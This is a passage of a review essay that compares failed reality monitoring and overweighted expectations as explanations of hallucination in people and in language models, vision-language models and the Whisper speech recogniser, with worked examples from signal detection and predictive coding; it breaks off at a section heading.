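# Failed Reality Monitoring and Misweighted Precision as Rival Explanations of Machine Hallucination

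## What counts as a hallucination in a person and in a machine?

In psychology, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no matching stimulus in the outside world, such as hearing a voice in a silent room or seeing a figure in an empty chair. Hallucinations are a common symptom of schizophrenia, but they also occur in dementia and Parkinson's disease, after loss of sight, under the influence of drugs, and in healthy people on the edge of sleep. Engineers now also say that an artificial neural network, such as the one behind a chatbot, hallucinates when it produces statements or descriptions that neither the facts nor its input supports.

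One explanation of hallucination in people is that the mind produces an ordinary inner signal, such as silent speech, and a separate checking process mistakes it for something real. Another is that expectation outweighs the evidence of the senses, so the perception itself is wrong. Both could also apply to machines, at least as hypotheses, and are easier to test against each other there, because a researcher can switch off one part of an artificial network and run it again on the same input.

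### Hallucination, illusion, imagery and delusion

The psychologists Peter Slade and Richard Bentall defined a hallucination as any experience like a perception that occurs without an appropriate stimulus, has the full force of the corresponding real perception, and is outside the person's voluntary control. *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015) presents this definition alongside rival definitions spanning two centuries.

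An illusion fails the condition about the stimulus, because a real object is present and the person misperceives it. *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* gives two examples from the psychiatrist Jan Dirk Blom: seeing a person in an empty chair is a hallucination, while mistaking the chair for a crouching person is an illusion. Mental imagery fails the condition about control, because most people can start and stop imagining a friend's voice at will. *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum and Comparative Information From Neurodegenerative Disorders* uses the lack of direct control over hallucinations to tell them from mental images in the clinic. A delusion is a false belief that need not involve the senses, and doctors were already distinguishing it from hallucination in *Hallucinations* (1908), an article in the journal *The Hospital*. A man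 convinced that his neighbours are plotting against him has a delusion, and if he hears them plotting through a silent wall, he is hallucinating as well.

Slade and Bentall's definition does not require the person to believe that the hallucination is real. In 1799 a man named Nicolai published an account of his own visions, which he knew all along to be unreal, and many patients today also know that their hallucinations are unreal. A person can therefore experience something as real without believing it is, so anyone proposing that some process labels a signal as real has to specify whether "real" means "experienced as real" or "believed to be real".

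The boundary between illusion and hallucination is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, notes that people see faces in curtains or clouds, which is an illusion by definition but feels much like a hallucination. Dolcini also cites evidence that particular features of a scene can trigger hallucinations.

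### Four machine failures with one name

Researchers on language models have no agreed definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from measuring a model's uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two tasks should be separate, and four said they had separated them in their own work.

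Machine hallucinations can be sorted by whether the output should have matched the world or a document the user supplied. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the usual names for these standards, factuality for agreement with the world and faithfulness for agreement with the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an invented example of each failure. In the first, a language model asked about extinct animals answers that hunters killed the last "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, though no such animal existed. In the second, an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a machine summary says the regulator rejected it. Some researchers would keep the word hallucination for failures of faithfulness alone. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)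 relates their argument that judging a fact takes an outside authority, whereas judging faithfulness only requires comparing the answer with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

The faithfulness failure is closer to the human symptom when the input is an image or a sound. A vision-language model, which takes in a picture and produces text about it, may mention objects that "sound plausible but lack visual grounding" (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, *VisER*, 2026). In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a small test built from pictures of objects with an essential part removed, current models consistently reported the missing part as present. Speech recognisers make similar errors. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that if a recording contains no speech, any text is a hallucination, because the correct transcript is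 empty.

In the last kind of case, there is no input to match. A network that has learned to generate images can keep producing them when a researcher feeds it random noise or disconnects its input. This is not a malfunction in an image generator, whose job is to produce pictures of things that are not there. It is more interesting in networks that researchers build as models of the brain, because people who lose their sight sometimes begin to see vivid and bizarre scenes, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome.

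"Expectation outweighs evidence" has a fairly clear meaning when a model describes a photograph, because the photograph is the evidence. The meaning is much less clear when a model answers a question about an extinct animal, because the prompt contains nothing that bears on the answer and the model can use only what is already stored inside it.

### The case for "confabulation"

Many authors think hallucination is the wrong word for what language models do, and some prefer confabulation, which in psychiatry means a false memory that fills a gap and that the patient reports without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a language model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. The model "is not 'seeing' something that is not there" but making things up. NIST, the American standards agency, lists confabulation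 among the risks of generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and treats hallucination as the colloquial word. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, use confabulation for text-only models but accept hallucination for speech recognisers, because these receive an audio signal.

The replacement term, "confabulation", is also a psychiatric metaphor, as *Confabulation* (2024) concedes while defending it, and researchers who use it have given it nearly contradictory technical definitions. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as an answer that is wrong and *arbitrary*, meaning that it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. Their example is a model that names the right molecular target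 of the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for the reverse pattern, a confident error that survives every rephrasing and every change of sampling settings, because they reason that the knowledge is likely to be missing or out of reach only when the error persists in this way. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, since the right answer was available to the model.

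A person and a machine can both give a confident false answer when their knowledge does not ensure a true one. Hallucination is the wider term, but confabulation, in the plain sense of filling a gap in knowledge with such an answer, is more useful for comparing theories.

### Inside a network, and how to interfere with it

An artificial neural network is a long series of calculations. Training on examples sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. A generative model is a network that has learned the patterns in its training data well enough to produce similar new text, images or sound. A language model is a generative model for text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats.

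Between the input and the prediction the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds, for every token, a list of numbers that summarises what it has computed so far. This list is the hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied most closely, it is 2,048 numbers long and passes through 28 layers. Each layer adds to the list without replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps:

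$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

In the attention step, several attention heads run in parallel. Each head scores how relevant the other available tokens are to the current one, then copies information from them in proportion to the scores. The feedforward step processes each token separately, and researchers often treat it as a place where the model stores facts.

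Because the pieces add up in this way, a researcher can change one and watch the effect. Let $F$ be some output of interest, say the probability of a particular word, and let $o$ be one internal piece, such as a head's output. The causal effect of swapping $o$ for another value $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o)$$

In ablation, $\tilde{o}$ is zero or an average value, so the piece stops contributing anything specific. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ablated parts of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, and tested it on 8,732 short clips of city noise. Before ablation, Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips. Silencing three of the 20 attention heads in the half of the model that produces text cut this to 24.10%, but raised the error rate on clear recorded speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Silencing a fourth head brought no further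 gain and raised the error rate on speech to 15.87%. The invented text therefore depends on those three heads, but the ablation doesn't show whether they contribute an expectation of speech or part of some check on that expectation.

Patching takes $\tilde{o}$ from another run of the same network. In the best-known example, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a model correctly completes a sentence about the Space Needle's location with "Seattle". When the experimenters scramble the words "Space Needle" with noise, the model no longer gives that answer. They then copy hidden states from the intact run into the scrambled one, one layer and word position at a time. If copying a state restores "Seattle", that state was carrying the fact.

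To steer a network, a researcher finds a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states, often by subtracting the average state in one condition from the average in another, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state $z$ while the network runs, so that $z$ becomes $z + \alpha v$. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) steered Whisper away from the states that go with invented transcripts. Their better method adjusted selected features of the hidden state rather than the whole state, and it cut the share of clips without speech that Whisper treated as speech from 86.88% to 27.33%.

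### A voice in a silent room

Someone sits alone in a quiet room and hears a voice say her name. The machine counterpart is easy to arrange. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played the largest current version of Whisper 42 clips of room tone, the faint hiss of a room with nobody talking. It produced words for 61.9% of them and some output, if only a full stop, for all of them. (The gap between those two numbers is a warning about published rates, which vary more than tenfold with the choice of what to count.)

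On the monitoring account, the voice begins as the woman's own normal inner speech. The fault is in reality monitoring, the process of deciding whether a signal came from outside or from within, so she hears her own words as coming from outside. Slade and Bentall similarly explained hallucinations as a failure to tell the real from the imagined. Whisper has a crude check of this kind. It computes the probability that a clip holds no speech, and discards the transcript if that probability is high and its confidence in the words is low. Aparin and colleagues report that the check often fails, because invented text tends to come with high confidence and a low no-speech probability. Someone who favours the monitoring account would place the fault in this check, because the network always produces some text and the check should have stopped the invented text.

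On the precision account, her hearing itself goes wrong. Perception combines what the system already expects, its prior, with sensory input, and weights each by its precision, which is roughly how reliable the system takes it to be. If the expectation of a voice gets too much weight, she hears the faint noise of the room as a voice. No separate label has to be mistaken, and a good monitor might still pass the result, since what reaches it already has the form of something heard. Zolkepli interprets Whisper's errors in roughly this way. The half of the network that produces text is a language model, and when the audio gives it little information, it relies on its prior and produces fluent text. This covers only part of the precision account, because relying on expectation is sensible when the evidence is poor. The account also requires that expectation get more weight than it deserves.

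Both accounts are claims about causes, and the output alone does not show which is right. A transcript reading "thank you for watching" over an empty recording looks the same whether a reality-monitoring check failed or a prior outweighed the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues insist that the same "symptom" in a language model can come from a missing fact, false training data or faulty reasoning. *DO-Bench* (2026) raises the same kind of problem for vision-language models, where an overall score cannot distinguish strong expectations from weak perception. Similar behaviour in people and machines does not by itself establish a shared mechanism either. De Boer and colleagues find close parallels in behaviour, including repeated phrases and a greater risk when the signal is weak, but hold that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally.

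Neither account needs the machine to be conscious. De Boer and colleagues describe the analogy as "functional rather than experiential", and a functional analogy is enough here. The accounts have to explain an experience in a person, but only an output in a network. A system that experiences nothing can still have a check that passes the wrong signal or a weight that is set too high.

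## How does a failed reality monitor produce a hallucination?

Psychologists first proposed reality monitoring to explain why people sometimes remember an imagined event as a real one, a far more ordinary mistake than hearing a voice in a silent room.

### From memory to perception

Someone may remember keys on the kitchen table but be unsure whether she saw them there or only thought about them. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a model of how people settle such questions. According to the summary in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988), people usually infer a memory's source later from its content, rather than storing the source with the memory. A memory of watching a film contains many details about the place, the time and how particular scenes looked, while a memory of a fantasy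 contains more traces of the mental work of inventing it.

If that is right, mental images that take little effort to form should be the easiest to mistake for percepts. Finke and his co-authors asked people to complete half-drawn symmetrical shapes in their heads. When the completion was easy, they later had more trouble than a control group remembering whether they had seen half of a shape or all of it. Harder completions did not have this effect. Simons, Garrison and Johnson conclude more generally in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring* that memories are not labelled with their source, so people always have to infer where a memory came from and can get it wrong.

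In 1990 Richard Bentall argued that hallucinations are errors of the same kind, in which a person attributes an internal event to an external source. *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991) lists findings that the hypothesis explains. People hallucinate more when they listen to white noise, which makes inner and outer sounds harder to tell apart. The faint speech movements that accompany ordinary inner speech also accompany heard voices, as expected if the voices are inner speech. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of signal apart (sensitivity) from how readily the person reports one of them (bias). According to the hypothesis, people who hallucinate should be readier to report an outside sound but no worse at detecting one, and Bentall and Slade had already found this pattern in two experiments.

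Johnson and Raye's model concerns memories, which a person can inspect at leisure, whereas a hallucination happens in the moment. Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) call the judgement made in the moment "perceptual reality monitoring", in a paper titled *Perceptual reality monitoring*. Two proposals from 2019 gave that judgement a mechanism. Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, borrowed a mechanism from machine learning. In the other, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau made the monitor the centre of a theory of consciousness, in which a person consciously sees something only when the monitor picks out the brain's representation of it. Lau developed the theory in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, and Michel sets it out step by step in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. The brain could have such a monitor even if the monitor does not explain consciousness.

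### Why inner signals need sorting

A neuron that responds to faces sometimes fires when no face is present. Michel points out that this spontaneous firing can reach the same rate as the response to a real face, so the firing rate alone does not show whether a face is there. Memory causes the same difficulty. If someone holds five objects in mind for ten seconds after they vanish from a screen, researchers can still read the objects' identities and positions from activity in visual areas. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before it appears, and deliberately imagining something uses many of the mechanisms we use to see.

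In all of these cases the brain represents something that is not in front of the eyes. A person who acted on every such signal would run from a bear after merely thinking of one. Similar first-order states must therefore have different effects depending on what caused them, and for Michel the reality monitor produces this difference.

The argument depends on imagining and perceiving overlapping in the brain. If each used separate neurons, the brain could tell them apart by the location of the activity and would not need a reality monitor. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) took this possibility seriously because brain scanners average over many thousands of neurons, which could make separate populations look like one. They compared it with two other models. In one, imagining something suppresses perception of it. In the other,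 imagery and perception add up to a single signal, which a person judges real if it passes a threshold. The adding model fitted best. People called a faint pattern real 41% of the time when imagining the same pattern, compared with 25% when imagining a different one.

### The cues, and why none is enough

The most obvious cue for telling imagery from sight is strength. Imagery is usually fainter and less detailed, which Dijkstra and colleagues attribute to how the brain's visual areas are connected. Signals from the retina enter the early visual areas through connections that make neurons fire. Imagery starts in high-level areas and sends signals back to the early ones through connections that mostly adjust existing activity. It also has the coarse spatial resolution of the areas where it starts. But some people have extremely vivid imagery and do not mistake it for reality, and most people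 can see something very faint without thinking they imagined it.

A signal's raw strength is also a poor guide because background activity varies. On Michel's account, how far the signal stands out from the usual noise matters more. The monitor therefore needs to estimate the noise. Tracking it exactly across the whole visual system is probably impossible, so the monitor may have to rely on assumptions.

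Cognitive control also helps people tell imagery from perception. A person can change an imagined couch from green to blue at will, but cannot do this to a real one. However, people control some of what they perceive, by moving their eyes or shifting attention, and they do not control all of their imagery. The intrusive images of post-traumatic stress disorder are involuntary, yet patients still recognise most of them as internal.

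Either predictability or surprise could suggest that a signal is internal. People generate their own images, so they ought to be able to predict them, which suggests that a predictable signal is probably internal. But real objects obey physics and do not pop in and out of existence, so a surprising signal could equally be the internal one. Dijkstra and her co-authors give the example of a polar bear that suddenly appears in the living room, which people would doubt was real.

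Eye movements help to distinguish real objects from faults in the eye itself, because the image of a real object slides across the retina when the eyes move, while the shadow of a blood vessel inside the eye moves with the eye. They may not help much with imagery, because the brain appears to shift its remembered images across the visual field in the same way when the eyes move. A monitor with access to the retina could still distinguish imagery from a real object, but Michel's monitor receives no direct input from the retina's output cells.

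Since every cue has exceptions, Dijkstra and her co-authors conclude that some higher-level process must combine the cues. The imaging studies that they and Michel both review point to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

### The label and the belief that follows

The monitor's output, as Michel describes it, has two parts. The first resembles what programmers call a pointer, a symbol that gives the address of stored information without repeating the information. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, any program can use a pointer to 100 to fetch the date without holding a copy. The second part is a verdict on the signal at that address. If activity at address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor's output would amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated".

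A fault in the monitor changes only the label on the first-order state. The state still represents the red dot as it would in ordinary imagery, so a researcher who could read both the state and the label would find a normal representation of a red dot wrongly labelled as perception.

The label then goes to whatever system forms beliefs. That system follows the pointer, retrieves the red dot and, if the verdict is favourable, produces a strong disposition to believe that one is present. Michel calls the disposition stubborn because it persists even when the person has good reason to think otherwise. He imagines a robot with colour sensors, a monitor and a perfectly rational system for forming beliefs. If the monitor wrongly passed a red signal, the robot could report that it knew nothing red was there but still had the urge to believe that something was. Similarly, Nicolai kept seeing his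 visions although he knew they were unreal.

On Michel's account, the monitor's output determines what a person *experiences* as real, and other knowledge can stop the experience from becoming a settled belief. Dijkstra and her co-authors are less sure, and describe an alternative in which the strength and precision of the first-order state make an experience feel real, while the higher-level monitor determines only the belief. If that were right, a failed monitor could not by itself produce a hallucination in Slade and Bentall's sense, which has the full force of perception. The person would instead have ordinary imagery and false beliefs about where it came from.

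People with Charles Bonnet syndrome usually know that their visions are unreal. Research has mostly linked these visions to spontaneous activity in sensory areas, not to frontal faults, which fits the alternative view that the strength of a signal alone makes an experience feel real. But very weak signals can feel real and very strong imagery can feel imagined, so strength alone cannot explain the feeling. Dijkstra and her co-authors suggest that the monitor might have two routes, a fast automatic one behind the feeling that an experience is real and a slower deliberate one behind the belief that it is.

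### A discriminator trained against a generator

In Gershman's example, a person in a wallpapered room seems to see the pattern at the edge of her vision, although her eyes pick up little detail there. She may be just as sure that the pattern continues behind her head, but she does not seem to see it there. The feeling of reality therefore cannot simply be confidence. Gershman suggests that her brain simulates the pattern in both places, and that a separate mechanism accepts the first simulation as real and rejects the second.

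He takes this mechanism from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Such a system consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs, for each sample $x$, a probability $D(x)$ that it is real. In the standard form, both networks train on one objective:

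$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{generated}}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term is large when the discriminator gives real samples a high probability of being real, and the second when it gives generated samples a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it, which the generator can do only by producing samples that pass for real. (Gershman uses a variant in which the discriminator judges an input together with an interpretation of it, but the logic is the same.)

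For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. At any particular $x$, its contribution to the objective is $p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

If a sample is nine times as likely to come from the world as from the generator, the discriminator should output 0.9.

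If the generator becomes perfect, so that its samples have exactly the same distribution as real ones, then $p_{\text{real}}(x) = p_{\text{generated}}(x)$ everywhere and $D^*(x)$ is one half for every sample. Even the best possible discriminator then does no better than chance. This is a good result for an engineer who only wants the generator and can discard the discriminator. It is a serious difficulty for a theory of reality monitoring, because as the brain got better at simulating the world, it would get worse at telling its simulations from reality. A person with a perfect generator would hallucinate constantly even if no part of her brain were damaged.

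A brain could avoid this if its generator never became perfect. The anatomy that Dijkstra and her co-authors describe would keep it imperfect, since signals that run backwards through the visual system stay weaker and coarser than signals from the eye. The permanent gap between imagery and sight would then protect the brain, and anyone whose imagery came too close to sight would lose some of that protection.

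The other way out is to give the discriminator evidence that the sample itself does not contain. Let $c$ be such a cue, for instance a record of the effort that went into producing an image. If real and generated samples are otherwise indistinguishable, the best discriminator becomes

$$D^*(x, c) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(c \mid x)}{p_{\text{real}}(c \mid x) + p_{\text{generated}}(c \mid x)}$$

and it beats chance whenever the cue differs between the two sources. Johnson and Raye's traces of mental work are a cue of this kind, and so is cognitive control. On this version the monitor can fail in a way that has nothing to do with how realistic the imagery is, because it can lose the cue. Inner speech that arrives with no record of anyone having produced it would seem to come from someone else.

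A machine could in principle do better than either, because software can attach the source tags that human memories lack and record which words came from a user and which from the network. But a tag shows only where a signal came from. An internally generated answer or expectation can be correct, so a monitor meant to stop false output also needs evidence about reliability. Michel's two sample verdicts mix source with accuracy, because "internally generated" is a claim about where a signal came from, while "reflects the world as it is right now" is a claim about whether it is accurate.

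### Three faults with the same rate of error

Suppose a reality monitor uses only a signal's strength to judge whether it is real. In this invented example, the strength of imagined signals is normally distributed around a mean of 1 and that of perceived signals around a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor labels a signal real if it is stronger than a criterion of 2.

An imagined signal has to land a full standard deviation above its mean to pass, which happens 16% of the time. A perceived signal passes unless it falls a full standard deviation below its mean, so the monitor accepts 84% of percepts. If the two kinds are equally common, no other criterion makes fewer mistakes. The optimal discriminator for these distributions works out as $D^*(x) = 1/(1 + e^{4-2x})$, and it crosses one half at exactly $x = 2$. (Nobody healthy takes one imagined object in six for a real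 one, so in people the two distributions must lie further apart, or other cues must help.)

At least three different faults would raise the share of imagery that passes to 50%.

| Condition | Imagery labelled real | Percepts labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy system, criterion at 2 | 16% | 84% |
| Biased monitor, criterion lowered to 1 | 50% | 98% |
| Insensitive monitor, label unrelated to strength | 50% | 50% |
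| Intact monitor, imagery strengthened to a mean of 2 | 50% | 84% |

A biased monitor distinguishes the two kinds of signal as well as before, but it accepts too much of both. Bentall's hypothesis predicts this fault. An insensitive monitor distinguishes them less well, and in the extreme case it rejects half of what the person sees and half of what she imagines. In the last row, the monitor works normally, applying the same criterion to the same cue, but the imagery is too strong.

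The hallucination rate is 50% in all three cases, but the second column differs. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to test real signals as well as imagined ones.

Even both columns together do not always show whether the monitor is faulty. A partly insensitive monitor, which reads each signal through enough extra noise to double its spread, accepts 31% of imagery and 69% of percepts with the criterion at 2. An intact monitor that receives the strengthened imagery accepts the same percentages if it moves its criterion to 2.5, the best position for the new distributions. A researcher could not tell from the answers alone which system had the faulty monitor, and would have to measure the imagery inside each one.

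Bentall and Slade's finding is similarly ambiguous. Suppose inner speech adds to whatever arrives from outside, as imagery does in Dijkstra and Fleming's model. Adding one unit of inner speech on every trial, whether or not a real voice is present, then changes a listener's answers exactly as lowering the criterion by one unit would. A faulty monitor would produce a changed bias with normal sensitivity, but so could unusually strong inner speech.

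### Faults at more than one level

Few of these authors put the whole blame on the monitor. Gershman, who writes mainly about delusions and extends the idea to hallucinations more tentatively, proposes a defect in each part. A faulty generator produces content that would be very improbable in the real world, and a faulty discriminator accepts it. His reason for wanting both is that a working discriminator ought to throw out anything so unlikely. Some patients with damage low in the prefrontal cortex lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces and form no strange beliefs about it. Patients with Capgras delusion seem to have a similar abnormality, and they conclude that impostors have replaced their relatives. A second fault would explain why only one group is deluded. (Gershman also expects a faulty discriminator to distort learning, since the brain would treat its own inventions as data.)

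Dijkstra and her co-authors allow for a failure at either level or at both. Simons and colleagues use this to explain why roughly one person in a hundred hears voices without seeking help or having a diagnosis. They suggest that spontaneous activity in these people's hearing areas may be so intense or so odd that a healthy monitor misclassifies it as a real voice. In schizophrenia, the activity may be even stronger and the monitor may also be impaired. Having two levels can also explain why some people, including some older adults, do poorly on reality-monitoring tests but apparently never hallucinate. Their monitors are weak, but perhaps no unusual activity reaches them.

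This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute, because some combination of faults in its two adjustable parts will fit almost any pattern of symptoms. Researchers can test the theory only if they can measure or disturb one part independently of the other.

There is also an objection to the idea of a single monitor for all the senses. If that monitor broke, one would expect hallucinations to be equally common in every sense, but Simons and his co-authors give rates in schizophrenia of about 59% for hearing and 27% for vision. They offer a partial reply. Inner speech may resemble real speech more closely than mental pictures resemble sights, so a monitor with one general fault would let more voices through than visions. This reply relies on differences between the signals, so the monitor alone no longer explains the pattern.

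A fault does not always clearly belong to one level. Michel describes a monitor with a criterion set for a steady level of background noise in the visual areas. When those areas become more excitable than usual, noise crosses the old criterion and the monitor classifies it as a genuine percept. This fits experiments in which people report more stimuli that are not there when their visual areas are already excitable. The fault could lie in the changed signal or in the monitor's failure to adjust to it. Blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see, may be the same error in reverse. If the damage lowered the average percept from 3 to 1 and the criterion stayed at 2, the monitor would reject 84% of genuine percepts.

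The account so far assumes that information flows only from the senses up to the monitor. Dijkstra and her co-authors raise the possibility that the monitor's judgment also flows back down, so that the brain amplifies signals labelled real and damps the rest. A slight bias in the monitor would then strengthen a stray piece of imagery, the monitor would more readily label the stronger imagery real, and the loop would repeat. The fault would start in the monitor alone, but by the time the person heard a voice, the first-order state would be abnormal too.

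## How do overweighted expectations produce a hallucination?

On the precision account, the first-order state itself is wrong, because the brain builds it partly from what it expects. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that the brain uses learned predictions to infer what caused its sensations. The modern version, called predictive processing, describes perception as a cycle in which the brain predicts its sensory input and corrects the prediction when it fails.

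### From prediction to percept

Predictive processing treats the brain as a hierarchy. In hearing, the lower levels might deal with pitch and loudness, and the higher ones with words, speakers and conversations. Each level sends a prediction to the level below, which compares it with the incoming signal and sends back the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level then changes its estimate to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats.

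Precision affects how far the estimate moves. In *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, Adams, Stephan and colleagues (2013) compare this to a t-test, in which a gap between the observed and expected averages counts for more when the data are less scattered. They propose that certain brain cells signal prediction errors and that precision sets how strongly those cells respond.

If the prior and the input both follow normal distributions, the rule for the update is

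$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{prior}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{input}}}{\pi_{\text{input}} + \pi_{\text{prior}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{prior}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{new}} = \pi_{\text{input}} + \pi_{\text{prior}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{prior}}$ is the expected value, $x$ is the input, and each $\pi$ is a precision. The bracket on the right of the first equation is the prediction error, and the fraction in front of it is the error's weight.

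Suppose the woman in the quiet room expects 0.8 on a scale where 0 is silence and 1 is a clear voice, perhaps because she thinks a friend is about to call her name. The friend does not call, so the input is 0 and the prediction error is −0.8.

| Condition | Input precision | Prior precision | Estimate in silence | Resulting precision | Estimate if a voice is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.96 |
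| Prior too precise | 4 | 16 | 0.64 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Input not precise enough | 0.25 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.84 |

In the healthy case, the error gets a weight of 4/5, which pulls the estimate down to 0.16, close to silence. Raising the prior precision to 16 cuts the weight to 1/5 and leaves the estimate at 0.64. Cutting the input precision to 0.25 instead gives the same estimate, because the two precisions affect it only through their ratio.

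The two faults produce different levels of confidence, which depends on the sum of the precisions. The overprecise prior results in a precision of 20, or a standard deviation of about 0.22, while the imprecise input results in a precision of 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 0.89. A system with the overprecise prior would assign a 73% probability to the true value being above the halfway mark of 0.5. A system with the imprecise input would assign 56%, and the healthy system 22%.

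In both faulty cases, the representation of the sound has changed. Michel's failed monitor mislabels a normal representation of a red dot, but here the brain's estimate of what is in the room has gone from near silence to something like a voice, so no later step has to mislabel it. The same fault also weakens the response to real voices, because the difference between the estimates for silence and for a voice shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

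If the hiss of the room really cut the precision of her hearing to 0.25, then 0.64 would be the best possible estimate, and the woman would be mistaken even though nothing was wrong with her brain.

Misweighting by itself delays the correction of a false expectation but does not prevent it. Suppose each estimate becomes the prior for the next moment, the room stays silent, and the brain assumes that the sound is not changing. The healthy system's estimate falls to 0.16 after one sample of silence. The estimates of both faulty systems take sixteen samples to fall that far, and then keep falling. A hallucinated voice that lasts for hours therefore also requires something that keeps renewing the expectation or stops the brain from learning from the silence.

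### Overprecise priors or imprecise senses

Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2019), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, attribute hallucinations to prior expectations that are given too much weight. Part of their evidence is that people who hallucinate in daily life are also more susceptible to hallucinations that experimenters induce by conditioning.

Others attribute hallucinations more to the input. In *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018) simulated a person taking turns in a conversation, and she hallucinated only when they lowered her sensory precision. They describe low precision as permissive because it lets a false expectation survive but does not supply one. In their model, the expectation comes from the person's own plans, since someone who believes it is her turn to listen expects to hear a voice. These plans would also keep renewing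 the expectation, at least while she believes she is in a conversation.

"Low sensory precision" could mean that the senses are noisy or that the brain gives good senses too little weight. If the senses are noisy, relying strongly on priors may be a sensible response. Duhamel, Mihali and Horga (2023), in *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases*, tried to separate noisy senses from altered priors in 40 healthy volunteers. The volunteers saw two flashes and pressed a key to reproduce the time between them. In this task, the prior pulls people's responses towards the average of the intervals they have already seen. The pull should be stronger when the intervals are long, because long intervals are harder to time, and weaker when the intervals vary widely, because experience then gives a vaguer prior.

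Volunteers more prone to hallucination responded differently to the spread of the intervals, but proneness was unrelated to the effect of interval length or to how finely they could tell durations apart, which was measured separately. These results favour a faulty prior over noisy senses as the explanation, though only in healthy people and for judgements of time. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the brain underestimates how reliable the senses are, because the task measured the actual noise in the senses, not the brain's estimate of it.

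An overweighted prior must also be an expectation of a voice to produce one. If the woman expected 0.1 with a precision of 16, a real voice would register at only 0.28, so she would miss it.

Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, tried to turn the strong-prior theory into a working model. Their simulated listeners had to decide whether a faint signal was present, and learned from the outcome how often to expect one. Earlier studies had found that people who hallucinate more report more signals and are more confident in their false reports, so a good model should show both tendencies. They first represented a strong prior as slow learning, in which new evidence hardly changes the expectation, but the listeners showed neither tendency. The listeners showed both when they also began with a bias towards expecting a signal.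 Sensory noise alone raised confidence in false reports without making reports of a signal more common.

The successful model combines an expectation of a voice with something that protects that expectation from correction, as the arithmetic requires. It does not explain where the initial bias comes from. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that the auditory system may have a standing expectation of speech, because speech matters so much to our species, and may therefore turn noise into voices, much as we see faces in clouds.

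### The case for weak priors

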